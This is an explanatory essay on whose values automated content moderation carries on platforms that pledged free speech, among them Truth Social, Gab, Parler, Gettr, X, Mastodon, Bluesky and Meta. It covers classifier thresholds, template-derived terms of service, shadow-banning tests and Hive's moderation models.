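# Whose values does automated content moderation carry? Judging platforms that promised free speech

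## What automated moderation is, and what these platforms promised

Content moderation is the enforcement of a social network's rules on what its users post. Facebook, YouTube and other large networks receive far more posts than any staff could read, so software makes most of the first decisions, while people write the rules, label examples to train the software and review some appeals. From 2016 on, a series of founders, mostly on the American right, argued that this system had become political censorship. They built or bought their own networks and promised free speech on them, then wrote rules too and adopted software to enforce them. If the old rules carried somebody's values, the new ones presumably do too, and anyone judging such a system needs to know whose.

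A platform can remove a post, leave it up with a label (a note that the claim is disputed, for instance), put it behind a warning, hide it from some viewers, such as minors, or demote it, which means showing it to fewer people. It can also suspend the author's account. Authors soon notice a removal, but a demoted post looks normal on its author's own screen. Users call demotion without notice shadow-banning. BitChute, a video site that promises not to shadow-ban, defines it as deliberately hiding or throttling legal content without notification. Under that definition, a platform could hide or throttle unlawful posts without notice and still keep its promise.

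### From a written rule to a decision

A program cannot apply a rule against harassment, for example, because the word is too vague. Someone at the company therefore narrows it to a category, such as insults aimed at a private individual. In doing so, they decide whether a town councillor counts as a private individual and whether a joke between friends counts as an insult.

The usual tool for the next step is a classifier, a program that scores a post for a category such as harassment, commonly from 0 to 1. Its developers train it on thousands of posts that people have already labeled as harassment or not, and it picks up whatever patterns of wording separate the two groups. The platform then sets one or more thresholds and acts on posts that score above them. For example, it might demote posts above 0.7 and remove those above 0.95. If the platform offers appeals, the author can have the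 post reviewed by a person or another program.

Engineers judge a classifier mainly by its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are harassment. At a threshold of 0.9, the program flags 50 posts, 46 of which are harassment, so precision is 92% and recall is 46%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 110 posts, 80 of which are harassment, so recall rises to 80% and precision falls to about 73%. The lower threshold catches 34 more abusive posts but also penalises 26 more innocent ones.

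We cannot tell from the data whether that is a good trade-off. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, so that seven in ten posts with a score of 0.7 break the rule. Let R be the harm from a wrongful removal and M the harm from a missed violation. Removing a post with score p is then worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + M). An owner who thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation should set the threshold at 0.9, and one who thinks they are equally bad should set it at 0.5. Choosing these weights is a moral judgment, and a published rule can omit them.

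Both figures also depend on the judgment of the people who labelled the test posts, since a post counts as breaking the rule if they thought it did. High precision means that when the program flags a post, the labellers usually agree. If the labellers share a blind spot, the figure will be just as high.

A newer method uses a language model instead of the sorted piles. A language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and current ones can follow written instructions. A platform can give one its harassment rule in ordinary English, along with a post, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. A rule used this way is called a policy prompt. The owner can then change what the platform removes by editing a sentence, whereas changing a classifier's categories would normally require new labels and retraining.

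Either kind of tool has an alignment target, the values or instructions its builders want it to follow. Complaints about moderation often conflate two problems. In the first, the system misses its target, as when a harassment classifier flags a poem. In the second, the system meets its target, but the critic objects to the target or to the person who chose it. Better engineering fixes the first problem but not the second, and may make the second worse.

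The quarrel over targets would be easier to settle if the values at stake had one correct ranking. The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, that they can conflict, and that no single ranking resolves every conflict. He called this view value pluralism and insisted that it differs from relativism. A relativist thinks a value is good only relative to the people or culture that hold it, so there is no standpoint from which to call them wrong. A pluralist can say that someone who sees no harm in death threats is wrong, because that person has failed to see a real good. But a pluralist also accepts that two platforms can both care about open argument and protection from abuse, and weigh them differently, without either being wrong. Many ratios of R to M are therefore defensible, though not all are.

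### The pledges

The main cases are five platforms, whose pledges come from different kinds of sources. Pew Research Center's *Alternative social media sites frequently identify as free speech advocates* (2022) quotes Gab's pledge from Gab's own site. Gettr's comes from the description embedded in its web page, which OONI (2022), a project that measures internet censorship, captured that December. Truth Social's comes from a securities filing by its parent company, Trump Media & Technology Group (2026). Rebekah Mercer, Parler's co-founder and funder, made that platform's pledge, and Elon Musk made Twitter's in the April 2022 announcement of his deal to buy it.

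| Platform | Founded or bought | Owner or founders | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 2016 | Andrew Torba | to "be the home of free speech online" |
| Parler | 2018 | John Matze, Jared Thomson, Rebekah Mercer | to counter the "ever-increasing tyranny and hubris of our tech overlords" |
| Gettr | 2021 | Jason Miller, chief executive; backing from Guo Wengui | "free speech, independent thought and rejecting political censorship" |
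| Truth Social | 2021, open to users from February 2022 | Trump Media & Technology Group, whose main shareholder is Donald Trump | "to end Big Tech's assault on free speech" |
| Twitter, now X | bought October 2022 | Elon Musk | "Free speech is the bedrock of a functioning democracy" |

These promises commit the platforms to little, because they are clearer about whom the platforms oppose than about which posts will stay up. Gettr's promise is also narrower than it looks, since rejecting *political* censorship leaves the site free to remove obscenity and abuse. The most testable promise is one that Pew Research Center found on Truth Social's homepage in 2022, of a conversation "without discriminating against political ideology". An outsider could in principle check it by comparing how the site treats equivalent posts from either political side.

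Mastodon and Bluesky grew out of other objections. Mastodon, which the German developer Eugen Rochko released in 2016, is free software that anyone can run on their own server, with their own rules. It is a response to the idea of one company owning the whole network. Bluesky began in 2019 as a project inside Twitter under Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, and became independent in 2021. Its designers wanted users to choose their own feeds and filters and to be able to leave without losing their contacts.

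UpScrolled is the newest, and its founder objects from a different political direction. Issam Hijazi, a Palestinian-Jordanian-Australian entrepreneur, launched it in June 2025 according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, or in July according to The New Arab's *What is UpScrolled, the pro-Palestine platform shaking up social media?* (2026). The New Arab describes the platform as promising more room for political expression, particularly for pro-Palestinian voices. It was small until January 2026, when TikTok's American business passed to new owners and some users looked for an alternative. Hijazi claimed, according to Fortune (2026), that it grew from about 150,000 users to more than a million within days. UpScrolled advertises "No shadowbans, no algorithmic games, no pay-to-play", and asks everyone who signs up to accept its community guidelines.

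### Who has the final say in December 2026

Torba still runs Gab, and Musk still controls X. Truth Social is active, and its owner, Trump Media & Technology Group, is led by an interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn. The company has called a shareholder vote for December 14 on a merger with TAE Technologies, a fusion energy company. Each side's shareholders would hold about half of the combined firm, so Trump's percentage stake would fall by about half.

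Parler's status is harder to establish. The media company Starboard bought it in April 2023 and took it offline the same day. That December it passed to PDS Partners. Fortune (2023) reported that PDS consisted of the new chief executive Ryan Rhodes, the marketing chief Elise Pierotti and others who preferred to stay anonymous. The app returned to Apple's store in 2024, by invitation only. A promotional item, TechMediaBreaks' *Parler Technologies, Inc. Launches $50 Million Private Placement* (2025), names a different chairman and chief executive, Yasser Elgebaly, and describes raising money for a stock market listing. Yet Law360's *Parler Backers Hijacked Social Media Co. From CEO, Jury Told*, a court report from September 2026, calls the app "defunct". Both descriptions are probably partly right, since a company still trades under the name and keeps a service online, but the network that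 conservatives flocked to in 2020 no longer exists.

That trial was about who had owned Parler. Matze accused Mercer and other stakeholders of scheming to strip him of his job and his 40% stake. Law360's *Parler Ex-CEO Wins $11M Over Ouster From Social Media Site* reports that in October the jury found he was owed $10.8 million for the stake. Control of Gettr is also unclear. Miller maintained that Guo, an exiled Chinese businessman, had no official authority there, but US prosecutors alleged that Guo controlled the company and financed it with fraudulently obtained money. *Gettr*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, repeats a February 2024 *Mother Jones* report that Gettr had laid off much of its staff, was close to shutting down and was in effect directed by one of Guo's lawyers. The site has stayed online since, though it is unclear who makes its decisions.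 The person who announces a platform's pledge may therefore not have the final say, and someone asking whose values its rules carry should look up its shareholders before turning to the chief executive's interviews.

The platforms with other objections are all running. A non-profit develops Mastodon, and operators govern their own servers. Bluesky, whose chief executive is Toni Schneider, had more than 48 million registered accounts in early December. UpScrolled was at least partly working on November 23, when a user called Jesse (2026) posted there about having trouble posting.

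### The Pew audit

The best early check of the pledges against practice is a 2022 audit by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. It covered seven sites: BitChute, Gab, Gettr, Parler, Rumble, Telegram and Truth Social. According to Pew's *The Role of Alternative Social Media in the News and Information Environment*, a site qualified if its posts were publicly accessible, the news media had mentioned it and it had at least 500,000 unique visitors in December 2021. A trained team examined each site's self-description, privacy features and moderation policy in April 2022 and updated the findings in August and September.

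All seven sites declared support for free speech. Four of them (BitChute, Gettr, Parler and Rumble) also declared opposition to censorship, and three presented themselves as alternatives to Big Tech. None stated a partisan leaning. All except Gab moderated posts for reasons beyond spam and legal requirements, including offensive content, violence, misinformation and, in some cases, political viewpoint.

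Pew Research Center's finding that six of seven sites moderated shows that those sites had rules, but not how often or how evenly they applied them. Pew looked for any moderation policy on each site and searched for news coverage of removals or bans, and a single policy page was enough for a site to count. Gab's status as the exception also depends on Pew's decision not to count legal compliance as moderation. Gab removed spam, banned posts that harm or exploit minors and let users report threats, but the researchers found no case of its removing a post or an account for misinformation or for offensive or harassing content. The audit is also limited by its timing and sample. It ended just before Musk bought Twitter, and because the seven sites' audiences were predominantly Republican, it cannot show whether platforms with left-leaning audiences keep such promises any better.

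Alongside the audit, Pew surveyed 10,188 American adults in May 2022. Among people who got news from at least one of the seven sites, 64% wanted freedom of information protected even if that allowed some false content. Among all adults, 61% wanted technology companies to restrict false information even if that limited freedom. The two groups weighted R and M differently, and the founders had found a real demand.

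### Why every platform removes something

Gettr, which opened in July 2021, came close to operating without automated moderation. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Topologies and Tribulations of Gettr* (2021) followed its first month. Without proper safety measures, the site filled with spam, gratuitous adult content and, in some cases, child exploitation imagery, which the researchers thought even cursory automated scanning could have caught. Sixteen of the images triggered PhotoDNA, a tool that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images and so needs no judgment about meaning. Gettr's chief executive, Jason Miller, defended its moderation, calling the study "completely wrong" and saying that the site used both artificial intelligence and human review.

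Outside firms also push these platforms to moderate. A social network needs a hosting provider, a payment processor and, to reach most of its audience, a place in Apple's and Google's app stores. Several hosting and payment providers dropped Gab, especially after it was linked to the 2018 shooting at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Parler added moderation features to get back into both app stores after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In August 2022 Google told Truth Social that it would not list the app until the platform did more about posts inciting violence. Some moderation decisions that look like the owner's choice may therefore reflect these firms' demands.

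A platform that only filtered spam and obeyed the law would still express somebody's values, though defenders of the hands-off position can fairly reply that no owner picked the legal minimum. Most spam is lawful, and so is most pornography, so a site that removes either goes beyond the law on somebody's judgment. Laws also differ from country to country. Telegram blocked or monitored content in Brazil at the government's request, and the same material may have remained available elsewhere. Gab came closest to the minimal position, offering a mute button instead of removal, which leaves the people who receive abuse to deal with it. A pluralist could accept that as one defensible way to weigh liberty against protection, but it was still Torba's choice, and in 2021 he reportedly told NPR, the American public radio network, that nobody was going to make him take messages down.

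## Reading the written rules for the owner's values

A platform's rulebook is the easiest part of its moderation to inspect, but it is often misread. Journalists have quoted odd clauses as proof of an owner's vanity when the wording came from a lawyer, an app store or a free template. It is best to check where a rule came from before treating it as evidence of the owner's values.

### Sorting the rules

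A rule can have four kinds of origin: a law, a supplier's demand, the needs of the service itself, or somebody's choice.

Legal duties are the easiest to recognise, because anyone can look up the statute. American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and Truth Social promises to do so on its *Child Protection* page. But one policy can mix duties and choices. The same page bans presenting sexual attraction to minors as a form of identity. That is lawful speech in the United States, so the ban is Truth Social's choice, though few people would object to it. Gettr's software deletes swastikas, and the company explains this by citing certain countries' laws on displaying Nazi symbols. It could have hidden such posts only in those countries, but it deletes them generally and advises users who want to criticise Nazism to leave the symbol out.

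Suppliers' demands are harder to see because contracts and warning letters are usually private. Some platforms reveal them by applying different rules to their apps and websites. The *Content Policy* of Scored, which hosts discussion forums, has a separate list of rules for posts made through an app-store app, and that list bans all nudity. Parler's March 2025 *Community Guidelines* describe a "Web-Only Filter" that hides a post from the phone app but leaves it on the website. These differences are a fair indication of what each company thinks Apple and Google require.

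Rules against spam, bots and password theft keep a service usable. Gettr says it bans parodies of its own support accounts because impostors could use them to steal passwords, which is a good reason for a rule that at first looks self-protective.

Whatever remains is chosen. Three questions then help to tell whether the owner did the choosing:

1. Does the rule protect the owner personally?
2. Did it change when the owner changed, or when the owner's stated views did?
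3. Does a rival with much the same audience manage without it?

The third question matters because, if the audience were demanding the rule, the rival would face the same pressure. The same reasoning applies to suppliers. If two apps are in the same store and only one has the rule, the store probably doesn't require it. None of the three questions is conclusive, because a rule can serve the owner and other users at once, as a rule against stalking does when the owner is famous.

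Answering the second question requires old versions of the rules. Web archives hold many, and regulators hold some. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*, a filing with the state's attorney general, attaches earlier and later texts of several policies. X Corp. says its February 2025 rewrite of the illegal goods policy left the scope unchanged, and readers can check this by comparing the two attached texts.

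### Truth Social and the free template

Truth Social published its terms in October 2021, months before the site opened, and two clauses made headlines. One forbade users to "disparage, tarnish, or otherwise harm" the company or its site, and let the company decide what counted as doing so. The other forbade "excessive use of capital letters", a habit Trump was famous for. McCluskey (2021), in *What's Allowed on Trump's New 'TRUTH' Social Media Platform*, took the first clause to mean that the site could ban anyone who criticised Trump or the site.

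Both clauses are boilerplate. They appear word for word in Piirainen's *Terms and Conditions Template*, a free document that the company Termly offers to website owners. The clause on disparagement is number 23 in its list of prohibited activities. Number 17 forbids harassing or annoying the company's employees, and Daily Dot reported both among Truth Social's "interesting additions" in 2021. Orenda's *Website Terms and Conditions Template*, a copy made for an unrelated organisation, is dated August 2020, over a year before Truth Social's announcement. This suggests that Termly did not copy the wording from Truth Social, although it last updated its page in 2026. Termly confirms that its generator includes the disparagement and capitals clauses by default. In context, the capitals clause concerns spam that interferes with other people's use of a site.

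The template also explains why Truth Social's terms echo Section 230, the American statute that shields websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts and over removals made in good faith. Techdirt's *Trump's Truth Social Bakes Section 230 Directly Into Its Terms* (2022) pointed out that the terms of February 2022 forbade posts that were "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, violent, harassing", a list that came almost verbatim from the statute. Trump had demanded the statute's repeal, so the borrowing looked like hypocrisy or a joke. But the template contains the same list, with the same small departures from the statute. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Truth Social’s Place in the Social Media IP Landscape* suspected similar copying in the section on users' submissions, which one of them thought somebody had copied from a media company without understanding it.

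The rules a company adds to a template, or cuts from it, are better evidence of its owner's values. Truth Social added a ban on "sexual content or language", and Techdirt also found "sugar babies" and sexual fetishes on the prohibited list. None of these is in the template. Devin Nunes, a former congressman and then the chief executive, had given Fox Business the reason a month earlier: "We want to be the most family-friendly site" (quoted in Techdirt's *Devin Nunes, CEO Of Trump's TRUTH Social*). The company had hired Hive, a moderation software vendor, to help.

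Truth Social chose to make its ban that broad. App stores don't explain it, since X allows adult material and remains in both. Protecting child users doesn't fully explain it either, at least today, because eSafety's *Truth Social*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, gives the platform's minimum age as 18. But the ban tells us little about Trump, since it doesn't shield him and Parler and Gettr also ban nudity. It may reflect Nunes's taste or his guess about what conservative customers wanted.

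An owner can still use a clause to do damage even if nobody chose it. Mashable reported in February 2022 that Truth Social had banned a user who made fun of Nunes. Such bans, if confirmed, are much better evidence of self-protection than the wording of the disparagement clause, which the company later dropped.

### Public Citizen's hidden posts

The best-known attempt to catch Truth Social hiding posts is *Truth Can't Handle the Truth*, a 2022 report by Public Citizen, a progressive consumer advocacy group. Its researcher, Cheyenne Hunt-Majer, tried six posts from her own account and checked whether each appeared on her profile and feed.

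| Test post | Result |
|---|---|
| The phrase "abortion is healthcare" | Missing, then visible five days later |
| A reply criticising people who regulate abortion | Never appeared |
| A post calling Trump's claims about the election worker Shaye Moss defamatory lies | Missing; the same text went through on a second try |
| An image of the singer Blake Shelton with a quotation in favour of guns | Never appeared |
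| A post calling the Ukraine war a joke and insulting Zelensky | Could not be posted |
| A Breitbart article blaming Obama for crimes by immigrants | Never appeared |

The site told Hunt-Majer that her abortion post had gone up when it hadn't, and she never received a notice about any of the six. Public Citizen concluded that Truth Social practises shadow-banning and censors more than its terms suggest.

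The test supports a narrower conclusion. At least four of the six texts had already drawn complaints from other users, so the failures cannot show how often ordinary posts disappear. The report describes no comparison posts, such as a harmless remark about the weather or a matching slogan against abortion. The test used one account and, for most of the texts, one attempt. The Moss result also counts against a simple list of forbidden phrases, because identical wording passed minutes or days later. A faulty queue could produce that pattern, as could a spam filter reacting to slogans that many people were pasting at once. Hunt-Majer thought the company had restored her abortion post because her TikTok video about it went viral, which is plausible, but a slow human review could also explain it.

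Goforth's *'The point was not to be censored'* describes a partial replication in which Daily Dot journalists tried the gun quotation, the Ukraine post and the Breitbart link. Each time the site reported success and the post then vanished, though one later returned. This makes a fault in Hunt-Majer's account unlikely, but the independently repeated results all concern right-wing posts. Goforth also reports that Truth Social removed a popular pro-Trump account's attack on 14 Republican senators, with an email attributing the removal to moderators "assisted by technology". On this evidence, Truth Social was hiding lawful political posts without notice in June 2022, in breach of the spirit of its pledge, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was favouring Trump's side.

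### Gab, Parler, Gettr and Frank

Gab opened with three rules, which banned illegal pornography, threats and terrorism, and publishing other users' confidential information (reproduced in Durusau, *Gab*, 2016; summarised in Michigan Public, *Feeling Sidelined By Mainstream Social Media, Far-Right Users Jump To Gab*, 2017). Gab allowed legal pornography behind a warning label. Its later terms of service prohibit all pornography, with an exception for nudity in protest, education or medicine.

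Andrew Torba's religion may not fully explain this change, because a supplier had asked for it first. In 2018 the payment processor Stripe froze Gab's account and told it to bar adult content, according to Gizmodo's *Stripe Freezes Gab's Account for NSFW Content*. Gab protested that it had hosted such content for two years without complaint, which suggests it wasn't already planning a ban. Stripe later dropped Gab anyway, so its demand alone can't explain why the ban lasted. A later payment processor could have demanded the same thing, or Torba could have kept the ban because of his own beliefs. Baptist News Global carries a report in which he explains a technical upgrade as a way to "preserve a parallel Christian society on the internet", and a podcast page for Torba, *Why Gab Rebuilt*, refers to building "for the glory of God".

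Gab's lack of a rule against hate speech is more revealing. Google removed the app from its store in August 2017 over hate speech, as the Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech* records. Such a rule might have got the app reinstated, but Torba never wrote one. INACH's *Antisemitism on Gab*, which comes from a campaign group, describes the refusal as deliberate and says that Gab's terms cite the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. Under pressure from two suppliers, Gab ended up with only the rule that suited its owner's stated beliefs. These are only two cases, though, and a website can survive more easily without an app store than without a way to take payments.

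Parler is a harder case. In June 2020 John Matze, its founding chief executive, posted a short list of rules banning pornography, obscene usernames, spamming people with abuse, death threats, and pictures of excrement in the comments. Left-wing users who had joined to taunt the site's conservatives then complained on Twitter that Parler had banned them. Some had plainly broken the rules, while others insisted that they had only disagreed. No outsider counted the bans or compared them with how Parler treated conservatives who behaved the same way. Matze was also offering a $20,000 "bounty" to a prominent progressive who would join, which fits badly with a plan to exclude the left. The bans show that Parler protected its regulars from hecklers, but it is unknown whether it would have protected left-wing users from conservative hecklers.

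Parler's *Community Guidelines* of May 2024, preserved on the US Supreme Court's website, define a hate group as one that advocates and practises hatred, hostility or violence towards people of a given race, religion, gender identity or sexual orientation, among other categories. The 2025 version still bans hate groups but omits the definition, and the only list it refers readers to is the State Department's register of foreign terrorist organisations. That register doesn't help readers decide whether an American group that campaigns against transgender people counts as a hate group. The edit came after a change of national government and around a time when it was unclear who controlled Parler, so its timing fits several explanations.

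Gettr calls itself "viewpoint-neutral", but it bans racial and religious epithets, and around the start of 2022 it expelled Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist with a large following among young Trump supporters. Gab also has an audience on the right, and it welcomed him, so such an audience doesn't determine the decision. Gettr's wish to stay in the app stores, which Gab was already out of, is enough to explain the difference, so the expulsion isn't evidence of anyone's private values.

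Frank is the clearest example of an owner's value in a written rule, though few people used the site. Mike Lindell, the pillow manufacturer and evangelical Christian who founded it, explained its rules in a video on the site before the launch in April 2021. Users could not post pornography or threats, use three named obscenities, or take God's name in vain. No American law or app store requires a ban on blasphemy, and a website can run without one. Frank's rivals for the same conservative Christian users, including Torba's Gab, had no such ban. Lindell announced the ban himself, and it reflected his own faith.

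### X under Musk

Some of X's rules, such as its policy on nudity, predate Musk. Baptist Standard's *Struggling X formalizes policy allowing XXX content* quotes the company's defence of adults' autonomy. It also quotes Jason Thacker, a Southern Baptist ethicist, who deplored the policy but pointed out that it only formalized what Twitter had long allowed. A critic of pornography could still fairly blame Musk for keeping it.

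The rule on live locations came from Musk. In November 2022 he wrote that his commitment to free speech extended to leaving up an account that tracked his private plane. On December 14 Twitter suspended the account and banned sharing another person's live location. The next day it suspended several journalists, including Ryan Mac of *The New York Times*, Drew Harwell of *The Washington Post* and Donie O'Sullivan of CNN. Most of those suspended had reported on the dispute or linked to the tracker. Musk accused the journalists of posting "assassination coordinates". He had reason to be frightened, since by his account a stalker had just followed a car carrying his young son. The rule can also protect other people, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. But the dates show that a danger to the owner produced it, within weeks of his promising to leave the account up. The weekend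 after the suspensions, Twitter also banned links to Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Truth Social and other rivals, then withdrew the ban almost at once after an outcry.

The treatment of "cis" fits a different pattern. The word, short for "cisgender", describes people who are not transgender. Musk dislikes it, and in June 2023 he posted that X considered it a slur. The following year, X began warning users who typed it that their post might contain a slur. Two months before Musk's post, Twitter had deleted the line in its hateful conduct policy that protected transgender users from deliberate misgendering. It later restored a weaker version for places where the law requires one. Each change is arguable on its own, since some people do use "cis" as an insult and many think a private company shouldn't police pronouns. Together, the changes moved protection from one side of the dispute over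 gender to the other, in line with Musk's public statements. Someone who read only the written policy would have missed the rule on "cis", which first appeared in a post by Musk.

### The same test on Bluesky, Mastodon, UpScrolled and Meta

Mastodon's values are the easiest to find because its developers announce them. Since 2019 they have listed servers on the project's website only if the operators accept a covenant, which includes "active moderation against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia". The covenant also has operating rules, such as daily backups and three months' notice before closing. The developers chose the moderation clause, which protects no owner personally but takes a side on questions, above all about gender, on which Gab or X would take the other. A server that rejects the covenant loses only its listing and keeps the software, which is how both Gab and Truth Social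 came to run on Mastodon's code. On the two servers the organisation runs, Mastodon's *Community Standards* reserve the right to act against posts that break no rule "but that we feel is unsuitable for our server". Parler's rules have a similar clause about preserving "our values", so a critic who objects to one should object to both.

Bluesky's guidelines permit labelled adult content and prohibit hateful abuse, and users can add their own filters. From December 2024 thousands of users demanded that the company ban Jesse Singal, a journalist whose articles on medical treatment for transgender minors they considered harmful, but it kept his account up. When users renewed the demands in October 2025, Jay Graber, then the chief executive, answered flippantly, and users mocked her on the site. In this case the leadership's idea of the rules prevailed over that of its most vocal users, and it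 favoured leaving speech up.

UpScrolled's founder still runs it, so its rules can't be compared before and after a change of owner. A reader can instead swap "Zionist" and "Palestinian" in its rules on hate and violence and see whether the wording treats the two alike. Owners who promise more room for pro-Palestinian voices face the same temptation to favor one side as owners who promised room for Trump's.

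Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the largest change. On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of its votes, ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and loosened the rules on immigration and gender. Meta's new policy on hateful conduct still forbids calling people mentally ill because of their race or religion, for example, but permits it because of their gender or sexual orientation, which Meta justifies by pointing to political and religious debate. Zuckerberg also raised the level of confidence the automated filters needed to remove a post. He admitted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. In the terms used earlier, he raised R relative to M.

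The owner was the same as before but his stated views had changed, so the answer to the second question is yes. Zuckerberg described the recent election as a cultural tipping point. But Trump, who had threatened him with prison, was two weeks from taking office. When a reporter asked Trump whether the changes were a response to such threats, he replied "Probably". Earlier, in October 2024, Meta had disabled Instagram and Threads accounts that tracked celebrities' private jets, including Zuckerberg's, citing a risk of physical harm much as Musk had for his own rule.

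### Five posts against the rules

Applying each platform's rules to a few posts is quicker than comparing the rulebooks in the abstract. The five posts used here are a photograph of a topless protester, a racial slur aimed at no one in particular, a joke that takes God's name in vain, a cartoon mocking the platform's owner, and the sentence "a man cannot become a woman".

| Platform and version of rules | Topless protester | Racial slur | Blasphemy | Mocking the owner | Claim about gender |
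|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Social, 2022 | Depends on whether it is "sexual" | Removable as "objectionable" | No specific rule | Ban on disparagement dropped; "objectionable" remains | No specific rule |
| Gab, later terms | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Parler, March 2025 | Banned | No specific rule; may get a warning screen | No specific rule | Risky: using a person's likeness needs permission | No specific rule |
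| Gettr, 2025 | Banned | Generally deleted | No specific rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| Frank, 2021 announcement | Pornography banned | Banned in at least one case | Banned | No announced rule | No announced rule |
| X, since 2024 | Allowed with a label | Depends on context | No specific rule | Allowed, without his live location | Allowed |
| Mastodon's own servers | Allowed behind a warning | Banned | No specific rule | No specific rule | Removable as transphobia |
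| Bluesky, October 2025 | Allowed with a label | Removable as hate | No specific rule | No specific rule | Usually allowed as opinion |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2025 | Allowed as protest | Banned | No general rule | Allowed | Allowed |

Gab and Mastodon would leave up the post showing the protester, while Parler and Gettr would remove it, so the split on nudity doesn't follow politics. The rules on gender do divide along political lines, though only Mastodon's are clearly against the post. No current rule in the table openly forbids mockery. The Parler entry comes from a badly drafted impersonation clause that, read literally, would ban most political cartoons. An owner who wants to silence mockers today would more likely use a word such as "objectionable", and only a record of actual removals would show that.

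### Whether rules follow owners or everyone else

Someone who runs a platform might object that its rules reflect outside pressure as well as the owner's values. Buckley and Schafer (2022), in *'Censorship-free' platforms*, argue that Parler, Gab, Gettr and similar sites created or adapted their moderation policies because Apple and Google forced them to, and that the resulting policies were often minimal. Advertisers and users also apply pressure, and governments can compel platforms to act. Truth Social, for example, acknowledges in its *Law Enforcement* guidelines that local law may require it to withhold posts.

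The reply succeeds for Gettr's removal of swastikas, probably for its expulsion of Fuentes, and perhaps for Gab's turn against pornography. It may also succeed for Meta's changes, since an owner who fears a president would write the same rules as one who has come to agree with him.

The best evidence of an owner's values comes from cases where the owner and some other party wanted different things. Musk's record with advertisers is mixed. In November 2023, as large companies were pulling their advertising after he endorsed an antisemitic post, he announced that X would suspend users for clear calls for extreme violence, and he counted the slogan "from the river to the sea" as implying genocide. That looks like a concession to the advertisers, but twelve days later he told them, with an obscenity, to stay away. They had not asked him to treat "cis" as a slur, no law required it, and most large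 rivals have no such rule, so that rule still counts as evidence of his own values. The live-location rule does too, at least as to where it came from. When Musk polled his users on the journalists suspended under it, a majority voted to reinstate them immediately, and he restored most of the accounts but kept the rule.

Lindell's ban on blasphemy still counts as evidence of his values, for the reasons already given. Pressure from suppliers can't explain Gab's refusal to write a hate speech rule, because Torba lost his place in Google's store over it. But that refusal is harder to separate from his users' wishes, as is Mastodon's covenant. People who want slurs left up go to Gab and people who want them removed go to Mastodon, so after a few years each audience agrees with the founder, and a survey of users would make the founder's choice look like theirs. The order of events helps somewhat,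 because Gab's three rules and Lindell's video both came before there was an audience to please.

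## Checking a bought classifier and its thresholds

Parler and Truth Social wrote their own rules, but both bought software to enforce them from Hive, a San Francisco company. Buying makes sense for a small network, which can rarely afford to label millions of examples itself. But it means the vendor's definition of "hate" or "nudity" also affects which posts are removed. Critics have to work out which company made the relevant choice before they blame the owner for a removal.

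### How Hive makes a classifier

Hive pays people by the task, often in bitcoin, to label pictures, video and text. It had more than 2.5 million of these contractors in 2021, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Social app Parler is cracking down on hate speech*. Hive's blog post *Updated Best-in-Class Automated Content Moderation Model* reports that the company trained its nudity model on more than 80 million human judgments. Engineers collected more labels for images that scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where the model was least certain.

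The labellers disagreed about some images, such as those of people in leggings or sheer clothing. Hive set the boundaries itself and relabelled the images to match, which raised accuracy by as much as 20%. Some of the old labels were mistakes, but whether leggings are "suggestive" is a matter of taste. On such images, the model became more accurate only in the sense that it agreed with Hive. The company's headline figure of 97% accuracy for nudity, against about 80% for typical outsourced moderators, presumably also measures agreement with Hive's boundaries. A swimwear forum and a church network might each set different boundaries.

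Hive's *Text Moderation* guide describes separate scores for hate, violence, bullying, sexual content and other categories, and the main ones measure severity from 0 to 3. A 1 for hate means that Hive considers the post mildly objectionable, not that the program is unsure. *FAQ / Text Moderation*, from Hive's competitor Sightengine, describes scores that run from 0 to 1 and reflect how likely someone is to find the text problematic. The formula R / (R + M) for setting a threshold needs accurate probabilities of a violation, so a platform can't apply it to Hive's text levels.

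Hive's *Text Moderation* gives examples for each level of hate in its class-by-class section. Hive's *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications* gives the default responses.

| Level | Some of Hive's examples | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slurs; comparing a group to animals; calling a group criminals; praising the Ku Klux Klan | Triggers moderation |
| 2 | "Homosexuality is a sin"; negative stereotypes; denying someone's gender identity | Marked for human review |
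| 1 | "White privilege doesn't exist"; "he's only being attacked because he's black" | Marked for human review |
| 0 | "My friend Jason is Jewish" | None |

Hive puts the statement that homosexuality is a sin, which many religious people believe, on the same level as negative stereotypes. A conservative church might call that a mistake, and a gay rights group might want the statement at level 3. A platform can choose the level at which it acts but can't reclassify the statement, so an owner who wants to remove stereotypes automatically but leave religious teaching alone can't do so with the severity setting. Hive also treats immigration status as sensitive. On a plain reading, a post calling illegal immigrants criminals, a common claim in American election campaigns, would be rated level 3.

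### What the platform decides

The platform chooses which categories to use and how to act on them. OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, was a Hive client when Truth Social, which bans sexual content, became one. The same nudity score could therefore count against a post on Truth Social but not on OnlyFans.

Hive splits hateful images into separate categories for Nazi, Ku Klux Klan, Confederate and terrorist symbols. Hive's *Visual Moderation* tells clients "it's up to you to decide" which ones matter. A Southern heritage site could use the Nazi category and ignore the Confederate one. But Hive still chose the categories, and it did not include one for the hammer and sickle, which Lithuania bans along with the swastika.

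The platform also sets the score at which it acts. Hive's *Visual Moderation* suggests, in its overview of image categories, starting at 0.9 and then testing thresholds on the platform's own posts. A client that stays at 0.9 treats a wrongful removal as roughly nine times as bad as a missed violation, perhaps without noticing. Unitary's *How to select thresholds* warns that the company tuned its defaults on internal data that may not resemble the client's.

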